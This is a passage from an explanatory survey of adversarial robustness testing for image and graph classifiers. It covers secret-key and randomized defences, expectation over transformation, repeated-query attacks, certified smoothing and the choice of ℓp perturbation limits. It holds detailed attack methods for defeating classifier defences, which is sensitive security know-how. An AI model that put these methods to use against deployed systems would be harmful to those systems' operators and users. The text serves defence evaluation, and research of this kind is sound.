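A robustness claim can also be too narrow to be useful. Athalye and colleagues argue that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and send it queries. The query requirement was decisive for defences based on secret keys.

### Defences with a secret key

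Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, and several research groups have tried to hide a classifier's gradients in a similar way. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) describes a key that the defender uses in both training and prediction, which gives the defender information the attacker lacks. In *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019), Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the defence and the training data, but not the key.

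AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, extended the idea to larger images. The simplest of their three methods shuffles pixel values:

1. Divide the image into blocks, for example of 4 by 4 pixels. With three colours, each block has 48 values.
2. Use the key to generate one random ordering of 48 positions.
3. Rearrange the values in every block according to that ordering.
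4. Train the network on rearranged images, and rearrange each new image in the same way before classifying it.

*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) notes that a block of n values has n! possible orderings. For 48 values that is about 10⁶¹, far too many to try. AprilPyone and Kiya's second method inverts half the values, at positions set by the key. Their third method, FFX encryption, replaces half the values with encrypted numbers.

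In AprilPyone and Kiya's best results, a CIFAR-10 network with FFX encryption classified 92.30% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 91.48%, compared with 46.44% for a fast form of adversarial training. The attacker had the weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried adaptive attacks, including one that combined gradients from 30 guessed keys. Attackers usually handle a processing step that is hard to differentiate by treating it as "no change" when calculating gradients. AprilPyone and Kiya argue that this fails here because a scrambled image does not resemble the original.

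AprilPyone and Kiya cite Carlini and colleagues' two conditions and say that their key meets both. Their claim that the key is easy to replace is weak. A computer can generate a new key instantly, but someone must then retrain the classifier to work with it.

There is also some evidence against non-extractability. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) used similar transformations for another purpose, to stop thieves from using a stolen model. A simulated thief started with a guessed key, rearranged its elements and kept the changes that improved the model's accuracy. This search found a usable key for FFX encryption, though not for shuffling or inversion. FFX-encrypted values carry almost no information, so the network relies on the unencrypted ones, and its accuracy rises noticeably when a guess gets more of their positions right. An attacker with the weights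 can therefore learn something about the key from the network's behaviour, at least for FFX, which had performed best under PGD.

Queries were a more serious problem for keyed defences. AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model excludes an attacker who sees the model's output under the correct key, and in their black-box tests the attacker queried the model with a wrong key. This is reasonable if every user must supply the key, but they also suggest storing the key inside a product such as a self-driving car, where anyone who can feed it images gets outputs under the correct key. Later in 2020, *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* acknowledged that gradient-free attacks still work on keyed defences because they don't need the key.

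*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) compares the damage done by two attacks on vision transformers trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images. Vision transformers are classifiers that divide a picture into square patches. The first attack used gradients but lacked the key. The second, Square Attack, queries the system with random changes and keeps those that help. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 8/255.

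| System | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under the gradient attack | Under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% |
| One key | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed networks, outputs averaged | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed networks, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% |

With one key, the system looked almost immune to the gradient attack but had practically no robustness to queries. Adversarial examples were as common as before; the gradient attack had failed because the attacker, without the key, was following the gradients of the wrong function. The result does not strictly refute AprilPyone and Kiya's claim, since they had excluded such queries and used a different kind of network, but it does show that they had excluded the attack that mattered.

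The system in the last row averages the outputs of three or all four networks, chosen at random for each query. Iijima and colleagues say this randomness is why robust accuracy rises to 76.50%. But only five selections are possible, so an attacker could send each query several times and average the answers. Standard Square Attack does not do this, so the true robust accuracy may be much lower.

Iijima and colleagues also compared their overall result, 76.29% under AutoAttack, favourably with the 71.07% of the best CIFAR-10 model they took from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. But the attacker of the ranked model had everything needed to calculate its gradients, while the attacker of their own defence lacked its keys. When they gave the gradient attacker one of the four keys, accuracy was still 95.65%, but it fell to 27.86% with two keys and to 0.26% with all four.

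Developers still propose keyed defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one that encrypts a file's bytes in blocks of 16 with the standard cipher AES before passing them to the classifier. This is meant to stop attackers from building a substitute model with the same preprocessing. The experiments with image classifiers suggest that such a defence also needs testing against an attacker who queries the real, keyed system.

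### Expectation over transformation

Fresh randomness is a better secret than a fixed key, but a secret can be legitimate without being useful. The averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against random defences is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a defence applies a random transformation t to the image before classifying it, the attacker looks for one altered image x′ that has a high loss across the whole known distribution T:

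$$\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(x')),y\big)\Big]$$

The search needs the gradient of this expected loss. An expectation is a weighted average, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so the gradient can move inside the brackets. The attacker then approximates the expectation with m draws:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla L(f(t(x')),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L\big(f(t_j(x')),y\big)$$

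The attacker makes these draws on a private copy of the system, and the draws need not match the one the defender later uses. At each step of PGD, the attacker uses the average of m gradients instead of a single gradient.

Averaging over draws makes a wrong sign less likely. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, but the slope varies between draws with a standard deviation of 4. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. The average of 30 draws has a standard deviation of 4/√30, or 0.73, so it has the wrong sign only about 9% of the time.

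### Random resizing and random pruning

Xie and colleagues' defence for ImageNet classifiers enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then adds a border of zeros to bring it to 331 by 331. The image's position inside the border is also random. An image of side r fits in (332 − r)² positions, and summing over the sizes gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

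One defence's developers tested an attacker who ignored the defence, one who assumed a single fixed pattern, and one who used a small fixed set of patterns. The strongest of these attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The developers dismissed an attack on a larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues found that the developers' attack had overfitted to the chosen patterns, and its perturbations did not work for others. Their own attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) to sample from the distribution of patterns. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031, and the classifier gave every altered image the wrong label the attackers had chosen for it.

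A randomised classifier may label the same image wrongly on one try and correctly on the next, so they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries. If it errs independently with probability q on each try, the chance of ten errors in a row is q¹⁰, which is 35% for q = 0.9 and 0.1% for q = 0.5. An attack therefore passes this test reliably only if it works for nearly all of the classifier's random draws.

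Stochastic activation pruning puts the randomness inside the network by setting some of each layer's outputs to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scaling up the rest. Its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step, after fixing a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At 0.031, it was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image on all ten tries.

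A tester could also remove the ambiguity by defining the classifier by its average output. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should use this average, since it is a fixed function of the image even when each single answer is random. The tester then has to draw enough samples to estimate the average well before declaring an attack successful, because with too few, an attack can appear to succeed by chance. Earlier tests typically used 10 to 30 samples, or only one.

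### Standard attacks on random defences

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested researchers' assumption that random defences defeat ordinary attacks and that breaking them requires EOT. They repeated published attacks with a single draw at each step. They measured how much computation each attack used by counting gradient computations, which equal the number of steps multiplied by the number of draws per step.

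| Defence | Computations with averaging | Computations with one draw per step | Success with one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |

With averaging, all three attacks had succeeded on every image. Without it, they needed many steps and, for random cropping, a much smaller step size. Gao and colleagues explain that taking many steps has the same effect as averaging, because the noise in each gradient largely cancels over hundreds of small steps while the consistent part accumulates. The original test of activation pruning had gone wrong mainly because it took only one step.

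Expectation over Transformation (EOT) still helps against defences with much more randomness, and Gao and colleagues do not advise testers to drop it. But a classifier has to label ordinary images correctly after these random changes, so developers usually train it on randomly transformed images. As the classifier learns to ignore the transformations, they become less able to interfere with an attack.

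Gao and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a classifier that checks only whether its input, a single number, is negative or positive. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift each number by up to 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first two columns of figures follow the calculations in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, and the last column is their product.

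| Version | Correct without an attack | Share of these still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, same threshold | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, threshold moved to suit it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack (middle column). By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the developer restores ordinary accuracy. By the usual definition of robust accuracy (last column), the noise never helps at this perturbation budget; it only makes the classifier get some inputs wrong before the attack.

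A similar pattern appeared with real images. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 was added, only 1.1% of targeted attacks succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained for it. But the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 14.7%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. After training on noisy images, accuracy rose to 77.9% and attack success to 29.5%. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 71.1% and attack success to 18.1%. Training with noise may therefore make a network somewhat harder to attack, but less accurate on unaltered images.

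### The effect of repeated tries

Fresh randomness can also help the attacker. Suppose that an altered image fools a random classifier with probability p on each try. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in }k\text{ tries})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1, an attacker who can try 20 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even with p = 0.01, 100 tries give a probability of about 63%. The attacker only needs to see whether each try worked, and doesn't have to improve the image between tries or know anything about the model.

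An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image to a deterministic classifier, which always gives it the same answer. A random classifier that errs on every image 10% of the time and a deterministic one that always errs on the same tenth of the images both have 90% accuracy in an ordinary test. But after 20 tries per image, the attacker has fooled the random classifier on about 88% of images and the deterministic one on 10%.

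An attacker can retry the same input against a randomised defence until it succeeds. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Using more copies makes the answer more stable and weakens the effect, but images near the boundary between two classes still get different answers on different tries. For every number of copies tested on CIFAR-10, including the 100 used in the original work, the random version was less robust to repeated tries than a version with fixed noise.

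Whether this counts against a defence depends on the stated threat model. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) define a successful attack through a formal game that allows only one adversarial example per original image. They regard repeated submissions as a trivial way to inflate the attacker's score. This rule suits a system that blocks a user after one failure. Lucas and colleagues' rule is more realistic for a website where anyone can upload the same picture again under a new account.

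Whether a randomized classifier counts as robust can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and how many must succeed, so a robustness claim should state both. An image that fools the classifier 10% of the time has one chance in ten billion of passing Athalye and colleagues' rule, which requires ten successes in ten tries, but an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

### Replacing random draws with fixed ones

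Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers avoid randomness where they can and, where they can't, also test a deterministic version of the defence. They made deterministic versions of three defences by using the same random numbers for every prediction, then attacked both the original and deterministic versions with projected gradient descent (PGD).

For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five copies. For a defence that adds noise and then nudges the image towards more typical images, their robustness was nearly identical. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness in these two cases came from the voting and the nudging rather than from the unpredictability of the noise.

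The third defence, DiffPure, supports their argument less clearly. It adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. Under attack, the random version kept 88% accuracy and the version with one fixed noise pattern kept 67%. With two alternating patterns, accuracy was 83%, and with three it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained without randomness, but a loss of 21 percentage points is large.

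Some of the gap may reflect real protection, because a perturbation that must work for several noise patterns is harder to find than one for a single known pattern. The changing noise may also have disrupted an attack that could have succeeded with better averaging. Gao and colleagues suspected that DiffPure had been tested too weakly, because its original evaluation used only 100 PGD steps and 20 to 30 draws per step. They could not settle the question because attacking a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

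Deterministic defences are also easier to check. Lucas and colleagues propose testing points on a regular grid within a one- to six-dimensional slice of the permitted region. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same slice, the defence is probably masking its gradients. On an undefended network, PGD with 20 random starts found every vulnerable image that any of their methods found. On k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients on purpose, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%. This comparison would be less clear for a randomised classifier, because the same grid point might produce an error on one try and not on the next.

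After breaking several randomised defences, Tramèr and colleagues reached the milder conclusion that added randomness rarely helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

### Where randomness helps

Randomised smoothing is the clearest example of such a role, because the noise makes a mathematical proof possible. Adding the same kind of noise to an image and to a slightly altered copy produces two clouds of noisy images that largely overlap. The share of the cloud that gets a particular label can therefore change only a little. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning label, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the result of the vote:

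$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64. A guarantee up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 with the same noise would require 99.87% of noisy copies to get the same label.

In practice, the defender estimates p from a finite number of random copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It holds even if the attacker knows the method, the weights and σ, but the noise must be drawn independently of the attacker's choice. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise, the accuracy they measured under attack hardly changed, but the proof no longer applied because an attacker could in principle tailor a perturbation to those exact noise patterns.

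Randomness also hinders attackers who can only send queries. Such an attacker makes a small change to the input and checks whether the scores move in the right direction, but random variation between answers can hide the effect. Averaging repeated queries removes the noise but multiplies the number of queries needed. In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone with few queries. They found no evidence that it works against white-box attackers, and name randomised smoothing as the only exception because it can certify a decision.

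The randomness that protects a classifier also makes it harder to test. Lucas and colleagues point out that black-box attacks are a standard way to expose masked gradients, and that randomness weakens these attacks. If PGD and a query attack both fail, that is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a randomised classifier than for a deterministic one.

Sharad and colleagues compared three defences that randomly change the input. The randomness helped against black-box attackers and those who knew only part of the system, but white-box attackers who used EOT and approximate gradients defeated all three defences. Stronger randomness forced those attackers to run more steps or make larger changes. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could be enough when an attacker must produce adversarial examples in real time or can make only very small changes. A defender who relies on randomness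 needs to show that the attacker faces those limits.

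## How large a change the attacker may make

Without a limit on the size of the change, every useful classifier has a robust accuracy of zero. An attacker asked to alter a photograph of a panda can replace it with a photograph of a gibbon. The classifier correctly answers "gibbon", but the test counts an error because it still uses "panda" as the true label. The same attack works on any classifier that doesn't give every input the same label. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "ship" would keep 10% accuracy under any attack, because a tenth of the test pictures show ships, and would therefore rank above every useful classifier.

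Testers allow only small changes and assume that these leave the true label unchanged. Carlini and colleagues explain that this assumption is why the classifier's new answer counts as a mistake. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the tester measures a change and where they set the limit ε.

### Four distances for one change

Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring values in an image by 6, −2, 0 and 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and leaves the rest alone. This change has a different size under each of the four common distances.

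| Distance | Definition | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 3 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 6 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 11 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squares | √(36 + 4 + 0 + 9) = 7 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 6 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the last three sizes become 0.043, 0.027 and 0.024, while the ℓ0 count is still 3.

All images within distance ε of the original x form a "ball" around it:

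$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

For an image with two values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner, and the ℓ0 ball with one permitted change is a cross made of two lines. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can change every value slightly, while one with an ℓ0 limit can change a few values by any amount.

For a change δ to an image with n values, the two most common distances are related by

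$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when the attacker changes a single value, and the right-hand ones do when the attacker changes every value by the same amount. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.0314. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values by this limit makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74, and an ℓ1 norm of about 96.

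An ℓ2 limit of 1.74 would still be a different test. It permits every change that the ℓ∞ limit permits, but also lets the attacker turn one pixel from black to white. That changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, almost 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Testers more often use an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Under that limit, an attacker can move one value by 127 steps or all of them by about 2.3 steps, so it and the usual ℓ∞ limit each permit changes that the other forbids.

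The gap also grows with image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 12.2. The defences that Dong and colleagues compared had ℓ∞ limits of 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

### Whether every image in the ball keeps its label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a separate study from the one on adaptive attacks, tested whether small changes really preserve labels. Write O(x) for the label that people would give an image x. The smallest change that moves the image into another class is

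$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\ \text{is a class other than}\ O(x)\}$$

Changes that make the image unrecognisable do not count here. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball around x contains a picture of something else, and a model that gives the whole ball one label mislabels that picture. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the true label has changed and the model's answer has not.

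ℓp distances match human judgement too poorly for any single ε to separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. In an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, the researchers replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of that size has to ignore the pineapple too. A one-pixel shift shows the opposite mismatch. Moving a thin white line on a black background one pixel to the side barely alters the picture for a person, but it changes some values by the full range from 0 to 1.

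A distance that matched human judgement would put every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new picture perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Finding the right distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

The researchers experimented on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, their program searched for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it more closely, within the limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

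| Limit on the change | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An ℓ0 version of the program succeeded on 55% of digits, and its successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

One of the classifiers tested was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate against changes of up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's label stays the same, even when the change to the digit leads people to label it differently.

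Training for robustness made this problem worse. Of the digits that people labelled differently after changes at ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that limit gave it for none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but in a series of networks trained with different values of ε, those trained with larger values also agreed with people less often.

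Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test images because the digits in MNIST are all centred and straightened. In this dataset, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Shifting and rotating the training images made networks rely less on such features, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

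### Correct answers that count as errors

Setting ε too large also lowers the score of a model that classifies images as people do. If an attack turns a 3 into a clear 5, the tester still compares the model's answer with the original label, so "5" counts as wrong and "3" counts as right.

The effect might have been peculiar to MNIST, where the images are simple black-and-white digits and the limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their best network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if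 at least two of the four labellers gave it.

By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the image now seemed to show an object of another class. The others no longer showed any object clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% (7,371 of 9,273).

The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. The researchers had separately fitted formulas to hundreds of training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount of training data. The predicted accuracy also levelled off near 90%.

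The 90% figure is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The three also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, though their accuracy on the altered versions was 25% lower. The result may not apply to weaker networks, because Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people. But if the estimate is roughly right, 100% is the wrong target for this test, and the gap between the best networks and people is smaller than the scores suggest.

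### A perturbation budget that is too small

At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and it falls only once ε is large enough to reach the nearest adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier's score for "panda" leads the next score by 6, and the lead is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with an average weight of 0.5. Changing every value by ε can reduce the lead by at most 0.5 × 3,072 × ε, so an attacker needs an ε of about 0.0039, or 1/255, which is one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file. With a smaller ε, the attacker can't change the classifier's answer on this image, even if its developers did nothing to protect it.

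*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of how testing only at a very small ε can mislead. It compares two networks that were trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and differ only in their last step. One assigns labels using the standard weighted sums, and the other picks the class whose typical internal representation is closest to the input's. Under a minimal ℓ∞ change, the first network's accuracy collapsed while the second's stayed high. A developer who tested only at that limit could therefore report good robustness for the second network, even though it was never trained to resist attacks. The comparison used a single gradient-based attack, so the second network may be less robust than it seems.

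A suitable ε is large enough to defeat ordinary models and small enough that people still give the changed image its original label. Attacking an undefended model at that ε is a simple check of the first condition. In Iijima and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an undefended vision transformer's accuracy fell to 0.00% at 8/255, which clearly meets the first condition. According to the human study, 8/255 narrowly fails the second.

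### The objection that real attackers ignore the limit

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the usual rules for attackers from a security standpoint. They counted well over fifty recent papers in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within an ℓp ball. They then looked for real attackers with different degrees of freedom.

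| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input with the required content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

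"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case in which the attacker had to make an unnoticeable change. Someone streaming a pirated match can widen the border around the picture because viewers do not mind, and spammers design their pictures from scratch, so they have no original to resemble. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

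Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of these images correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly. An attacker submitting random images would need about 14 tries on average to find an error in the undefended network and about 8 in the adversarially trained one.

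Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. If a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{ordinary accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Suppose the undefended network's robust accuracy is zero and the defended network's is 45.8%, the lowest figure Mądry and colleagues reported. The defended network does better only if more than about 10% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. A stronger attack would lower the defended network's robust accuracy and raise the threshold.

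Later security research supports parts of the criticism. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that researchers often give attackers information they would rarely have in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, including whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients.

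### Whether failure under small changes carries over

Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp limits do not match real threats well. Their reply is that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones as well, so these tests are still useful. This follows directly if the realistic attacker can make every change that the ℓp attacker can. Write B for the ball and A for everything the realistic attacker could submit. If A contains B, then

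$$\max_{x'\in A}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\ \ge\ \max_{x'\in B}L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

The worst case over a set of allowed changes is at least as bad as the worst case over any smaller set it contains. Someone who uploads an image file to a website can set every pixel to any value, so they can submit any adversarial example from the smaller set, provided they know enough about the model to find it.

When attackers do not control a model's inputs directly, a limit on the size of the change can allow inputs that they could not produce. A system that detects intrusions on a computer network might receive the number of packets in a connection, their total size and their average size. An attack that changes the three numbers independently can produce a combination that no real connection could have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such correlations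 as one reason gradient-based attacks are impractical in this field. Similarly, someone who paints a road sign cannot set each pixel of the camera's image. In these cases, a model can fail on inputs within the limit and still withstand every attack that anyone could carry out.

A defence's success against small changes is weaker evidence of security, even against an attacker who controls every pixel. Athalye and colleagues note that imperceptible adversarial examples outside a defence's stated limit are often easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only background pixels, which left the digit easy to read. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit in a random place and direction, without using the network's weights or training data. Half of these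 attacks succeeded within six tries.

A larger ε would not have solved the problem, because a ball large enough to contain the background changes would also contain pictures of other digits. A network robust to the whole ball would have to give those digits the wrong label.

If attackers control the pixels, a test limited to small changes can expose a weak defence but cannot show that a defence is secure. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the ℓp rules as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would work more widely. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions by 2018 were trained directly for the ℓp score and did not seem to generalise to other threat models.

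### Several norms and unseen attacks

Later results on generalisation are mixed. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were the most robust in their comparison and kept some robustness under threat models they had not been trained for. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network trained on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. They also cite several studies in which robustness to one kind of small change reduced robustness to another.

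Robustness under one norm guarantees some robustness under another. No single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, so a CIFAR-10 network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) also withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.031. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is far larger, so robustness at that limit has to be measured separately.

If a threat model lets the attacker choose between two balls, an image is safe only if no attack in either ball succeeds. Suppose a classifier has 60% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 50% under ℓ2 attacks. If the ℓ2 attack succeeds on every image that the ℓ∞ attack does, accuracy against an attacker with both options is 50%. If the two attacks overlap on as few images as possible, it is 10%. The average of the two scores, 55%, is too high in either case. The tester has to record the results for each image, because the combined accuracy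 can't be calculated from the two scores alone.

An attacker may also combine different kinds of change in one image. In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues let the attacker rotate and shift a digit slightly before adding a change within an ℓ∞ ball. As ε grew, it became harder to train a network that withstood both. This is reasonable because at large ε the attacker could turn some digits into others, and a network shouldn't keep the original label for those.

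### Limits for graphs

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using their features and the edges between them. In Cora ML, a standard dataset, the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. An attacker might add or delete edges to make the network assign a paper to the wrong field.

The adjacency matrix A records each possible edge as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. An ℓ∞ limit is useless here, because adding or deleting an edge changes an entry by exactly 1. A limit below 1 permits nothing, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker rewrite the whole graph. Researchers therefore usually limit the number of changed edges, which gives an ℓ0 ball:

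$$\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$$

Here Ã is the altered matrix and Δ is the number of edges the attacker may add or delete. The factor of 2 appears because the matrix records each undirected edge twice.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) sets Δ in two ways. For attacks on the whole test set, Δ is a share of all edges in the graph, up to 15%. For attacks on one node, it is a share of that node's degree (the number of edges it has), up to 200%. At 70%, an attacker targeting a node with 10 neighbours may change 7 edges. A fixed number would treat nodes unequally, since three changes could cut off a node with three neighbours but would hardly affect one with fifty.

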